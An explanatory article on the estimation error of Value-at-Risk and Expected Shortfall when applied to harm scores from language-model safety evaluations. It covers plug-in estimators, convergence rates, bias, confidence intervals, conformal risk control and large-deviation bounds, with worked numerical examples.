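# Estimation error for tail-risk measures from finite samples that are not independent and identically distributed

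## What is a tail-risk measure, and how is it estimated from a test?

A tail-risk measure is a number that describes the worst outcomes of an uncertain process. The two most common measures come from finance. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small probability, such as 1%. Expected Shortfall, also called Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), is the average loss in that worst 1% of cases. Researchers who test language models also use both measures, because a model that almost always answers safely may still do most of its harm in a few responses. Testers cannot observe the true value of such a measure, so they estimate it from a finite sample. The error in the estimate depends on the measure, the sample size and whether the observations are independent.

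### From a test to a harm score

In a typical test, the tester collects prompts, the model answers them, and a judge gives each response a harm score, a number that is higher for worse responses. The judge may be a person but is often another language model, and the scale varies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models and scored the responses with a judge model that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted a response as harmful if it scored at least 0.75, which converts each score to 0 or 1. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) used a finer scale. Three judge models rated the responses of 11 language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, and a formula combined the ratings into one score with practically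 no upper limit.

A model can have a better average score than another and still have a worse tail. Abhishek and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly better mean score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463, where lower is better), but a worse average over the worst 5% of prompts (3.782 against 3.499). The worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45 prompts, so the gap in the tail could be due to which prompts happened to be in the set. Abhishek and colleagues also found that some models ranked next to each other were statistically indistinguishable.

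### The quantile and Expected Shortfall

Let X be the harm score of a random response and α the tail fraction, meaning the share of worst outcomes under study. The tail quantile q is the harm score that a share α of responses exceeds. With some distributions no score fits exactly and with others several do, so the formal definition takes the smallest score that at most a share α exceeds:

q = smallest t for which P(X > t) ≤ α

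Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average harm score within the worst share α of responses. For continuous scores this is simply E(X | X > q). Bartl and Eckstein (2026), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, use a form that also covers scores with ties:

ES = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here q(u) is the score that a share u of responses does not exceed, so the integral averages all the quantiles from q up to the worst response. ES is therefore never smaller than q. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer ES to the quantile for toxicity scores. They argue that a single quantile gives no information about more extreme quantiles and so often understates the risk.

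There is another way to write ES, which does not require q in advance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that

ES = min over c of { c + E[(X − c)⁺] / α }

where (X − c)⁺ is the amount by which X exceeds c, or 0 if it does not. To see why, raise c by a tiny amount. The first term grows by that amount, while the second shrinks by the same amount multiplied by P(X > c)/α. As long as more than a share α of responses exceeds c, raising c lowers the total, and once fewer do, it increases the total. The minimum therefore lies at c = q, where the expression equals q plus the average excess over q within the worst share α, and that is ES. The original proof assumed a distribution without jumps, but the formula holds for any real-valued score, as Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*,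 point out. It matters for estimation because it reduces ES to the minimum of an ordinary average, and statisticians know a great deal about the errors of averages.

### The plug-in estimator on 20 scores

The tester does not know the distribution of X. The plug-in estimator puts the sample in its place: it treats the N observed scores as if they were the whole distribution, each with weight 1/N, and takes the quantile and the ES of that. Suppose a test yields these 20 scores, in ascending order:

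0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4, 3.0, 5.0

At α = 10%, the worst share is the two responses with scores 3.0 and 5.0. The quantile estimate is 2.4, the smallest score that no more than two others exceed. The ES estimate is the average of 3.0 and 5.0, or 4.0. The minimum formula gives the same number. At c = 2.4, the two excesses are 0.6 and 2.6, their sum divided by 20 is 0.16, and 2.4 + 0.16/0.1 = 4.0. No other value of c gives a smaller result. For example, c = 2 gives 4.2 and c = 4 gives 4.5.

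The share α need not correspond to a whole number of responses. At α = 12.5% it covers two and a half of them, so the third-worst response enters with half its weight and the average over the worst share is (5.0 + 3.0 + 0.5 × 2.4) / 2.5 = 3.68. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) works through similar cases with six equally likely losses. At α = 1% the worst share is a fifth of one response, and both plug-in estimates equal 5.0, the largest score in the sample. Both equal the largest score whenever α is smaller than 1/N, whatever the true tail looks like.

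If the worst score were 50 instead of 5.0, the quantile estimate at α = 10% would stay at 2.4, while the ES estimate would rise from 4.0 to 26.5. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that the quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. This makes its estimate more stable, which helps when the data on extreme losses are poor, but it also lets someone run a small risk of an enormous loss without affecting the measure. The worst responses are usually the reason for running a safety test, which favors ES, although its estimate is noisier.

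### Scores that are only 0 or 1

Many safety tests record only whether a response was harmful, scoring it 1 if it was and 0 if not. The harm rate p is the probability that a response in deployment is harmful. The (1 − α)-quantile of the score is 0 if p ≤ α, because at most a share α of responses then scores above 0, and it is 1 if p > α.

ES behaves differently. When p is below α, the worst share α contains all the harmful responses, which make up a share p of the total, and harmless ones fill the rest. Its average is p/α. When p is above α, the worst share contains nothing but harmful responses and its average is 1. Hence

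ES = min(1, p/α)

In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) give the financial version, a bond that loses a sum N with probability p. When p < α, its quantile is 0 and its ES is Np/α. At α = 1%, the two measures compare as follows.

| Harm rate p | Quantile | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.9% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |

With a 0-or-1 score for harm, the 1% quantile is the same for a model that never does harm and one that does harm nine times in a thousand. ES separates the two, but it is just 100p when the harm rate p is at most 1%, and it stays at 1 for any higher p. Estimating ES from such a score therefore amounts to estimating p, and measuring severity requires a graded score.

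The quantile can also miss harm when a tester splits it into categories. Suppose 0.8% of responses contain instructions for a poison, another 0.8% incite violence, and none does both. Each category has a 1% quantile of 0, but the combined score has a 1% quantile of 1. Acerbi and Tasche used the same arrangement, with two bonds, to show that the quantile of a sum can exceed the sum of the quantiles. The ES of a sum never exceeds the sum of the ES values. In this example, ES is 0.8 for each category and 1 for the combined score.

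Tied scores make it easy to miscalculate ES. Suppose one of 20 responses is harmful and scores 1, the rest score 0, and α = 10%. The plug-in ES is the average of the worst 10% of scores, here the worst two, which is 0.5. The sample quantile is 0, so averaging all scores at or above it gives 0.05, and averaging only those strictly above it gives 1. As the number of independent scores grows, the plug-in ES converges to the true ES with probability 1, as Acerbi and Tasche proved. The sample quantile is not guaranteed to converge, because if p equals α exactly, it keeps switching between 0 and 1 however large the sample gets.

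### An example with a known answer

To judge an estimate, we need an example where the true value is known. Suppose a test consists of 10,000 scored responses, α is 1%, and the harm scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that P(X > t) = e^(−t). Solving e^(−q) = 0.01 gives a true quantile of q = ln 100 ≈ 4.605. In an exponential distribution, the mean excess over any threshold equals the mean score, here 1, so the true ES is about 4.605 + 1 = 5.605. Norton and colleagues derive both formulas for a general mean.

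The plug-in quantile of this test is the 101st largest score, and the plug-in ES is the average of the 100 largest. The other 9,900 responses affect the ES estimate only through their number. The largest score in such a sample is about 9.8 on average and contributes about 0.1 to the ES estimate, so no single response dominates, which makes the exponential a mild case. In a Pareto distribution, where the probability of exceeding a score s falls as s^(−a), ES is a/(a − 1) times the quantile if a > 1. ES is therefore twice the quantile when a = 2, but it is infinite when a ≤ 1.

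### The two meanings of α

Roughly half of the literature uses α for the tail fraction, and half uses it for the confidence level, which is one minus the tail fraction. Papers that use α for the confidence level write 1 − α where the formulas above have α. Other papers use α for something else.

| Work | Worst 1% of outcomes | Meaning of α |
|---|---|---|
| Bartl and Eckstein | α = 0.01 | tail fraction of losses |
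| Acerbi and Tasche | α = 0.01 | tail fraction of profits, with signs reversed |
| Sarykalin and colleagues | α = 0.99 | confidence level |
| Norton and colleagues | α = 0.99 | confidence level |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β = 0.99 | the threshold, c above |
| Chen and colleagues | β = 0.99 | the highest risk the user accepts |

A single text sometimes mixes the conventions. Sarykalin and colleagues define α as a confidence level but also print a formula for ES that averages the quantiles from 0 to α, which is correct only if the levels are tail fractions. For the exponential scores, using α = 0.99 in that formula gives about 0.95, the average of the best 99% of responses, instead of the correct 5.605.

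### The draws behind every score

A response results from three draws. The first is a user from some population, such as schoolchildren, programmers or people trying to get around the safeguards. The second is the prompt that user writes. The third is the model's response, which is generated partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and instructions another.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the prompt produces a given behaviour. For harmful behaviour, the harm rate p is the average elicitation probability over prompts as they occur in deployment. A single response can miss harmful behaviour that a prompt has some probability of producing. When Angell and colleagues took one answer per request from Llama-3.1-8B, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6%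 of the 313 requests yielded a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests yielded at least one. Neither figure measures p, because all 313 requests were harmful and ordinary users mostly ask for other things.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score accordingly:

total variance = variance of the expected score between prompts + average variance of the score within a prompt

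Suppose two models each have a harm rate of 0.1%. In the first model, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. In the second, one prompt in a thousand always produces harm and the rest never do. If the tester takes one response per prompt, the two models' scores have the same distribution, and therefore the same quantile and expected shortfall. All the variance is within prompts for the first model and between prompts for the second, but the tester can detect this difference only by sampling the same prompts repeatedly.

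Most estimation theory assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every observation comes from the same distribution and none carries information about another. This requires a fresh draw from the user population for every observation, with unchanging weights. Those weights must also match deployment if the estimate is to describe deployment, so a tester who recruits half the users from professional attackers is estimating the tail of a different mixture. Each prompt must be a new draw from everything such users might ask, so fifty variations on one template do not qualify. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) models a test's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen super-population. Each prompt must also get only one newly generated answer, and the tester must use the same sampling settings as in deployment for the result to carry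 over. Ten answers to one prompt are independent evidence about that prompt's elicitation probability but not about p.

Real tests meet these conditions only in part. Bartl and Eckstein call the i.i.d. assumption idealized even for the financial data they have in mind. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but they also name a mismatch between the two as one reason tests miss failures. Abhishek and colleagues use a fixed set of 901 prompts and say that their scores are not meant to estimate real-world harm rates. When the prompts are fixed, only the responses are random, but the result then applies only to those prompts.

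The judge also adds error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. A judge that is too lenient shifts all N scores in the same direction, so collecting more prompts does not correct the error.

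## How fast do the estimates converge when the samples are independent?

When the scores are i.i.d., the errors of both plug-in estimates usually shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving an error takes four times as many responses. The error at a given N depends mostly on how many responses fall in the tail and how widely their scores are spread.

### The quantile

The sample quantile is at most t exactly when no more than Nα of the observed scores exceed t, so we can study the quantile's error by counting the scores that exceed t. Each score exceeds t with probability P(X > t), independently of the others, so this count is binomial with mean N·P(X > t).

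Now let t lie slightly above the true quantile, at q + s/√N, and let f(q) be the density of the scores at q, roughly the share of responses per unit of score. Going from q up to t lowers the probability of an exceedance from α to about α − f(q)s/√N. The expected count is then Nα − f(q)s√N, with a standard deviation of about √(Nα(1 − α)). The permitted number, Nα, therefore lies f(q)s/√(α(1 − α)) standard deviations above the expected count. For large N a binomial count is close to normal, so the error of the sample quantile is close to normal too, with mean 0 and

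variance of the quantile estimate ≈ α(1 − α) / (N f(q)²)

The density appears in the denominator because, where scores are sparse, a few extra or missing exceedances shift the estimate a long way. In the example with 10,000 exponential scores and α = 1%, the true quantile q is 4.605 and the density there is e^(−q) = 0.01. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 / (10,000 × 0.01²) = 0.0099, so the standard error is 0.0995.

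### Expected Shortfall

The plug-in ES is the minimum over c of c + (average of (X − c)⁺)/α, and the minimum lies at the sample quantile. A function is nearly flat around its minimum, so putting the true q in place of the sample quantile changes the result only by an amount of order 1/N. What remains is an ordinary average of the N independent terms q + (X − q)⁺/α. Their mean is the true ES, and the usual central limit theorem gives

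variance of the ES estimate ≈ Var((X − q)⁺) / (α² N)

For exponential scores, (X − q)⁺ is 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise exponential with mean 1. Its variance is 0.02 − 0.0001 = 0.0199, so the standard error of the ES estimate is √(0.0199 / (0.0001 × 10,000)) = 0.141, compared with a true ES of 5.605.

As Bartl and Eckstein state it, the theorem requires a finite variance and a quantile function that does not jump at 1 − α, but it does not require a density at q. Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, proved it for distributions that are continuous and strictly increasing at the quantile, whereas earlier proofs had assumed a smooth, positive density.

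Zwingmann and Holzmann also derived the joint distribution of the two estimates. If the density at q is positive, their covariance is about (1 − α)(ES − q)/(N f(q)). In the exponential example, their correlation is 0.71, so a test that overstates the quantile will usually overstate ES as well.

Knowing the true quantile doesn't necessarily help. A tester who knows q can estimate ES by adding up all scores above q and dividing by Nα. This estimate is also correct on average, but in the exponential example its standard error is 0.57, four times that of the plug-in estimate. The number of scores above q varies from test to test, and each extra one adds at least 4.605 to the sum. The plug-in estimate avoids this source of noise because it always averages the 100 largest scores.

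### The number of tail observations

For exponential scores, the two variances simplify to (1 − α)/(Nα) for the quantile and (2 − α)/(Nα) for ES. When α is small, both depend almost entirely on Nα, the expected number of responses beyond the quantile.

| N | α | Nα | Standard error of quantile | Standard error of ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.095 | 0.138 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.0995 | 0.141 |
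| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.316 | 0.447 |

A test of 10,000 responses is therefore roughly as informative about the worst 1% as a test of 1,000 is about the worst 10%. Bartl and Eckstein mention that 250 observations with α = 1% is a common case in finance, and it leaves about three points in the tail. In their view, any method that relies on the data alone must fail in that case.

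The shape of the tail matters as well. Bartl and Eckstein computed 1/f(q) and the standard deviation in the ES theorem for several distributions. For 10,000 scores and α = 1%, their constants translate into these standard errors:

| Distribution of scores | True quantile | Standard error | True ES | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 0.037 | 2.67 | 0.046 |
| Exponential | 4.61 | 0.10 | 5.61 | 0.14 |
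| Pareto, a = 4 | 3.16 | 0.079 | 4.22 | 0.18 |
| Lognormal | 10.2 | 0.38 | 15.2 | 0.82 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 20 | infinite |

The relative error of ES rises from under 2% for normal scores to more than 5% for lognormal ones, although each test has 100 tail observations.

### Confidence intervals without a known distribution

The tester has to estimate the standard error from the same sample, which is easy for ES. The tester can raise every score below the sample quantile to the quantile and take the standard deviation of the resulting N numbers, as Chen and colleagues do, then divide it by α√N. For the 20 scores in the earlier example, with α = 10%, this gives a standard error of about 1.3 on an estimate of 4.0. If the worst score were 50 instead of 5, the standard error would be about 24. A tester whose sample happens to miss such a response therefore underestimates both ES and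 the standard error.

The standard error of the quantile depends on the density at q, which is hard to estimate in a sparse tail. Chen and colleagues use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed scores with replacement and measures how much the estimate varies across these samples. Lehmann and Paromau (2025), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, warn that the ordinary bootstrap is unstable for quantiles other than the median. It also cannot produce values beyond the observed minimum and maximum, which matters near the ends of the distribution.

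Order statistics, which are the scores sorted by size, give a better interval for the true quantile q. If the distribution is continuous, the number K of scores above q is binomial with N draws and probability α, whatever the distribution's shape. The a-th largest score is above q exactly when K ≥ a, and the b-th largest is not above q exactly when K < b, so the interval from the b-th largest to the a-th largest score contains q with probability P(a ≤ K ≤ b − 1).

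With 10,000 responses and α = 1%, K has mean 100 and standard deviation 9.95. The interval from the 120th to the 81st largest score therefore contains the true quantile with probability about 95%. For exponential scores, it typically runs from 4.43 to 4.82. This is almost the same as 4.605 ± 1.96 × 0.0995, but the tester can calculate it without the density or a normal approximation for the scores. A tester who only wants an upper bound can take the 84th largest score, which is at least q in slightly more than 95% of tests.

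Small samples do not allow such an interval, because even the largest score falls below the true quantile with probability (1 − α)^N. Lehmann and Paromau calculate that a two-sided 95% interval for the 1% quantile requires at least 299 observations, and a 99% interval 459. At α = 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995 for 95% confidence. The 20 scores above are too few even for α = 10%, because 0.9²⁰ is about 12%.

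No comparable interval exists for ES unless the scores have a known maximum. A response with a probability of one in a billion can raise ES by any amount if its score is high enough, but a test of 10,000 responses will almost never contain it.

### Where the 1/√N rate fails

Many harm scores form two clusters, with harmless responses near the bottom of the scale, harmful ones near the top and few in between. If the share of harmful responses is close to α, the quantile falls in the sparse region between the clusters. Zwingmann and Holzmann showed that if the density drops to zero at q like the k-th power of the distance from q, the error of the quantile estimate shrinks only like N^(−1/(2(k + 1))). For k = 2 this is N^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many responses. The ES estimate keeps its normal limit and its 1/√N rate, because it depends so little on the exact position of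 the threshold.

If the region between the clusters is empty and exactly a share α of responses lies above it, the quantile function jumps at 1 − α. The sample quantile then keeps switching between the two clusters, as it does for 0-or-1 scores when p = α. Bartl and Eckstein point out that no estimator of the quantile can converge reliably in this case.

ES still converges at the usual rate when there is a jump, but its error is no longer normally distributed. Take a 0-or-1 score with a harm rate of exactly 1% and α = 1%, so that the true ES is 1. About half of all samples of 10,000 responses contain at least 100 harmful ones and give an estimate of exactly 1. The rest give estimates that are too low, and the average error over all samples is about −0.04. If a sample contains more than 100 harmful responses, the standard error estimated from it is 0, which is too low.

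Infinite variance slows the convergence of ES but not of the quantile. In a Pareto distribution with a between 1 and 2, ES is finite but the variance of the scores is not, and the error of the plug-in ES shrinks like N^(−(1 − 1/a)). For a = 1.5 this is N^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many responses. The quantile converges at 1/√N for any a, since its variance involves only the density at q. Even with finite variance, the normal limit can badly understate the probability of a large error at a given N, so bounding that probability requires a different method.

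### Judges that give only a few grades

If a judge returns only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, the scores have no density, so the variance formula for the quantile does not apply. The sample quantile is often more accurate than the formula would suggest. Suppose 0.4% of responses score 1 and another 2.6% score 0.75, which makes the 1% quantile 0.75. In a test of 10,000 responses, the expected number of 1s is 40, and the estimate would be too high only if there were more than 100, so it is almost certain to be exactly right.

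The quantile estimate becomes unstable when the boundary between two grades lies close to α. If 0.95% of responses score 1, the true quantile is still 0.75, but more than a quarter of such tests will find over 100 scores of 1 and report 1. The order-statistic interval handles this case correctly. With 95 scores of 1 in the sample, it runs from the 120th largest score, which is 0.75, to the 81st largest, which is 1, so it includes both grades. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) proves that ties never reduce the interval's coverage below the binomial probability. The coverage equals that probability if the distribution is continuous at the quantile. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) traces the method to a 1972 work by Noether. It adds that the interval shrinks to a point as N grows if the distribution has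 a jump at the quantile, as it does here.

For ES, coarse grades are a problem only if the share of responses above some grade is exactly or almost exactly α. With a 0-or-1 score and a harm rate p below α, Bartl and Eckstein's variance formula gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N)/α. At p = 0.1%, α = 1% and N = 10,000, the standard error is 0.032, or 32% of the true ES of 0.1, because the test contains only about 10 harmful responses.

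### The second-order term

The central limit theorem describes the error for a sufficiently large N but gives no indication of when N is large enough. Bartl and Eckstein showed that for bounded scores the typical error of the plug-in ES can be as large as a constant times

σ/√N + L/N

where σ² = Var((X − q)⁺)/α². The number L limits how steeply the quantile function rises near 1 − α, and where a density exists it is about 1/f(q). The second term is larger than the first when N is below L²/σ². They write that earlier work on ES had overlooked it.

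With exponential scores and α = 1%, L is about 100 and σ is 14.1, so the second term dominates only when N is below about 50. A sample that small contains on average half a tail observation, which is too few to be useful. For the other finite-variance distributions in the table above, the threshold is between about 20 and 70, so samples below it are also too small to be useful.

The threshold L²/σ² can be very large when scores are clustered. Suppose 1% of responses have scores spread evenly between 1 and 1.1, 0.1% score between 0 and 1, and the rest score 0. At α = 1% the true ES is 1.05. The quantile function rises from 0 to 1 within a thousandth of the distribution, so L = 1,000, while σ is only 0.58. The threshold is therefore about 3 million, up to a constant factor.

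In a test of 10,000 such responses, the central limit theorem gives a standard error of 0.006. But about one test in six contains 90 or fewer scores above 1. With 90, the worst hundredth also includes ten lower scores, which average about 0.5, so the ES estimate drops to about 0.995, nine standard errors below the true value. A tester whose scores show a gap near the quantile should therefore not rely on the standard error alone, even with thousands of responses.

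### Why the plug-in ES is too low on average

The error was downward in this example, and any bias in the plug-in ES is always downward. van Beesten, Koning and Morton (2024) give a short proof in *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs*. For any fixed c, the sample version of c + E[(X − c)⁺]/α is correct on average. The plug-in ES overfits the threshold to the sample by using whichever c makes the sample version smallest, so it can never be larger than the sample version at the true q, whose average is the true ES.

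With exponential scores, the bias is −0.005 with 100 tail observations, −0.05 with 10 and −0.42 with one. With 100, it is less than a twentieth of the standard error, so a tester can ignore it. In heavy tails, the average error is misleading because a few very large overestimates offset many moderate underestimates. For a Pareto tail with a = 1.5, the share of tests that come out too low approaches two thirds as N grows. In the simulations in *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022), plug-in estimates also typically understated the risk, especially with heavy tails and small samples. The paper proposes a bootstrap correction.

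Van Beesten and colleagues reverse the bias by taking the threshold from a second, independent sample. The estimate is then too high on average, which is the safer direction for a harm score. Once the threshold is fixed, the estimate is also an ordinary average, so standard confidence intervals for averages apply. But splitting 10,000 exponential scores into two halves replaces a downward bias of 0.005 with an upward bias of about 0.01 and raises the standard error from 0.141 to 0.2. This increase in standard error is much larger than the bias removed, and van Beesten and colleagues say that their procedure is not meant for cases where samples are expensive.

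### Conformal control of the tail

Besides measuring the tail, a tester can use conformal risk control to choose a setting of the system that keeps its risk below a target. The method uses a calibration sample and does not assume a particular distribution. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models. They filter responses by a cheap machine score and control the ES, or another tail measure, of a more trustworthy human score.

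They generate a set of candidate responses to each calibration prompt and obtain a machine score and a human score for each response. For a cutoff λ, they keep the candidates whose machine score is below λ and record the worst human score among them for each prompt, or 0 if none remain and the model declines to answer. This recorded score never falls as λ increases. They then compute the plug-in ES of the recorded scores across prompts, add a margin for the standard error, and choose the highest λ for which this upper bound stays within the target at that λ and every lower one. In deployment, the system samples responses until one has a machine score below λ.

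The paper's introduction describes its guarantees as finite-sample, but the theorem for this main version is asymptotic. As the number of calibration prompts grows, the probability that the true ES meets the target becomes at least the chosen confidence level, such as 95%. The theorem requires bounded, continuous scores and prompts drawn i.i.d. from the deployment population. Refusals all score 0, which violates continuity, but these ties lie well below the tail as long as the model answers most prompts.

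Chen and colleagues also give two versions that are valid for any N. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the observed and true shares of scores below any value. With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.0136. The method therefore assumes that the top 1.36% of the distribution has the maximum possible score. This includes the entire worst 1%, so the bound on the 1% ES equals that maximum. The bound can be lower only with more than 18,400 prompts. The other version, based on the Berk–Jones statistic, is tighter near the ends of the distribution but still more conservative than the asymptotic method.

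In an experiment with 10,000 prompts and responses from LLaMA 2 7B, all three versions kept ES below the target on held-out prompts, and the asymptotic one needed the fewest attempts per answer. This support is limited. The tail fractions were 50%, 25% and 10%, so the 6,000 calibration prompts left at least 600 in the tail. The "human" scores came from the toxicity classifier Detoxify, and the machine scores came from a version of it retrained on biased data. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment at most 15 times, too few to check whether a guarantee with 95% confidence fails no more than 5% of the time.

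Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, obtained a finite-sample guarantee for ES that requires only exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution, as is true of all i.i.d. data. They fix a threshold t without looking at the calibration data and convert each loss L to t + (L − t)⁺/α. They then add one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss to the N real ones and choose a setting at which the average of all N + 1 converted values stays within the target. The ES of the next loss is then within the target, provided that losses are bounded and change in only one direction as the setting increases. The guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a setting that is too lax. For scores between 0 and 1 and α = 1%, the imaginary observation raises the average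 by at most 0.01 when N is 10,000, but when N is 100 it alone brings the average almost to the maximum score. Yeh and colleagues tested their method on tumour images and battery storage, not on language models.

A third method does not assume exchangeability. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, update the cutoff and a running estimate of the threshold c after every response. After T responses, the plug-in ES of the observed losses is at most the target plus C/√T, for any sequence of bounded losses, even one that an adversary chooses. This finite-sample guarantee covers only the losses already observed, not the ES of a population. The constant C also grows quickly as the tail fraction shrinks. For scores between 0 and 1 and a tail fraction of 1%, the main terms in their proof give a C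 of nearly 2,600, so the bound falls below the maximum score only after more than six million responses.

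## How likely is a large error?

A standard error measures the typical size of a test's error, but not how often a test goes badly wrong, for instance by reporting a 1% quantile that 2% of responses exceed. Large-deviation theory fixes the size of the error and describes how quickly the probability of an error that large falls as the sample size N grows. If the probability falls roughly like e^(−N·I), the constant I is the large-deviation rate. At a rate of 0.003, every additional thousand responses divides the probability by about 20.

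*Large deviations for method-of-quantiles estimators of one-dimensional parameters* (Bignozzi, Macci and Petrella, 2016) sets out the formal definition, which assigns a rate I(x) to each possible value x of the estimate. The rate is 0 at the true value and positive elsewhere. The probability that the estimate lands in some region falls at the lowest rate in that region, so the least unlikely way of making an error determines how fast the probability of that error falls.

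### The rate for the quantile

If x is below the true quantile, the share s of responses that score above x is larger than α. As in the derivation of the standard error, the estimate is at most x exactly when the number K of scores above x is at most Nα. K is binomial with N draws and probability s, so the probability that the estimate is at most x is the binomial probability that K ≤ Nα.

For any θ > 0, the quantity e^(−θK) is at least e^(−θNα) whenever K ≤ Nα. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can exceed a multiple of its mean, therefore gives

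P(K ≤ Nα) ≤ e^(θNα) · E[e^(−θK)] = [ e^(θα) · (1 − s + s·e^(−θ)) ]^N

The right-hand side is smallest when e^(−θ) = α(1 − s) / ((1 − α)s). Substituting this value yields

P(estimate ≤ x) ≤ exp(−N · kl(α‖s))

kl(α‖s) = α ln(α/s) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − s))

The function kl is the relative entropy between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are α and s. It is 0 when α and s are equal and grows as they move apart. The same bound holds in the other direction. If x lies above the true quantile, s is smaller than α, and the estimate exceeds x only if more than Nα scores exceed x.

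Let α = 1%. If 2% of responses exceed the reported value, the rate is 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.98) = −0.00693 + 0.01005 = 0.00312. If only 0.5% exceed it, the rate is 0.00693 − 0.00499 = 0.00194.

| | Estimate too low | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|
| True share above the reported value | 2% or more | 0.5% or less |
| Rate per response | 0.00312 | 0.00194 |
| Bound at N = 1,000 | 4.4% | 14% |
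| Largest exact probability at N = 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Bound at N = 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| N for a bound of 5% | 960 | 1,540 |
| N for a bound of one in a million | 4,430 | 7,110 |

The rates differ because a small count is more likely to double by chance than a larger count is to halve. With N = 1,000, an estimate is too low only if there are at most 10 exceedances when the expected number is 20, and too high only if there are at least 11 when the expected number is 5.

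At N = 1,000 the bounds are four to eleven times the exact probabilities, but no bound with a larger exponential rate would be correct. Bignozzi and colleagues cite a theorem that the logarithm of the exact probability, divided by N, converges to −kl(α‖s) if the scores' distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing. The upper bound requires only that the scores be independent and come from one distribution, and it holds for every N.

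Neither result requires the scores to have a finite variance or even a finite mean, because the rate depends on x only through the share s. For exponential scores with mean 1, the two reported values in the table are 3.91 and 5.30, and the true quantile is 4.61. For a Pareto distribution with a = 1/2, whose mean and ES are infinite, they are 2,500 and 40,000, and the true quantile is 10,000. The errors are much larger for the Pareto distribution but have the same probabilities. As Bignozzi and colleagues note, any relabelling of the scores that keeps their order leaves the rate unchanged.

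For small errors, the rate agrees with the central limit theorem. Bignozzi and colleagues show that the curvature of the rate function at the true quantile is the inverse of the theorem's variance, so close to q the rate is about (x − q)² f(q)² / (2α(1 − α)). For larger errors, the two differ. In the exponential example, the low and high estimates are both off by 0.69, so the normal formula gives each a rate of 0.00243. With 10,000 responses, that rate gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is far too high for the low estimate and more than 100 times too low for the high one.

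Looser bounds for the quantile are common, and they can be much weaker in the tail. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which replaces kl(α‖s) with 2(s − α)². At α = 1%, for an estimate that 2% of responses exceed, this lowers the rate from 0.00312 to 0.0002 and raises the one-sided bound at N = 1,000 from 4.4% to 82%. They also derive a confidence interval for the quantile that doesn't require knowing the distribution. At 95% confidence and the same α, its upper end lies beyond the largest observed score until N reaches about 74,000, whereas the order-statistic interval works from 299 responses. The inequality is weak here because it bounds the error over the whole distribution at once and doesn't account for how little counts of rare events vary.

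### Expected Shortfall when the scores have a maximum

ES depends on how large the worst scores are, so a similar bound needs some limit on them. The simplest limit is a bounded scale. In *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (2007), Brown proved that the probability that the plug-in ES is off by more than a given amount then falls exponentially with sample size. This holds for both underestimates and overestimates of the risk, but the bound for underestimates is tighter.

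A bound on overestimates follows almost immediately from the argument behind the downward bias: the plug-in ES is never larger than the average of the N terms q + (X − q)⁺/α, whose mean is the true ES. If scores lie between 0 and 1, each term varies over a range of at most 1/α. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of terms with a limited range, then gives

P(estimate ≥ ES + t) ≤ exp(−2α²Nt²)

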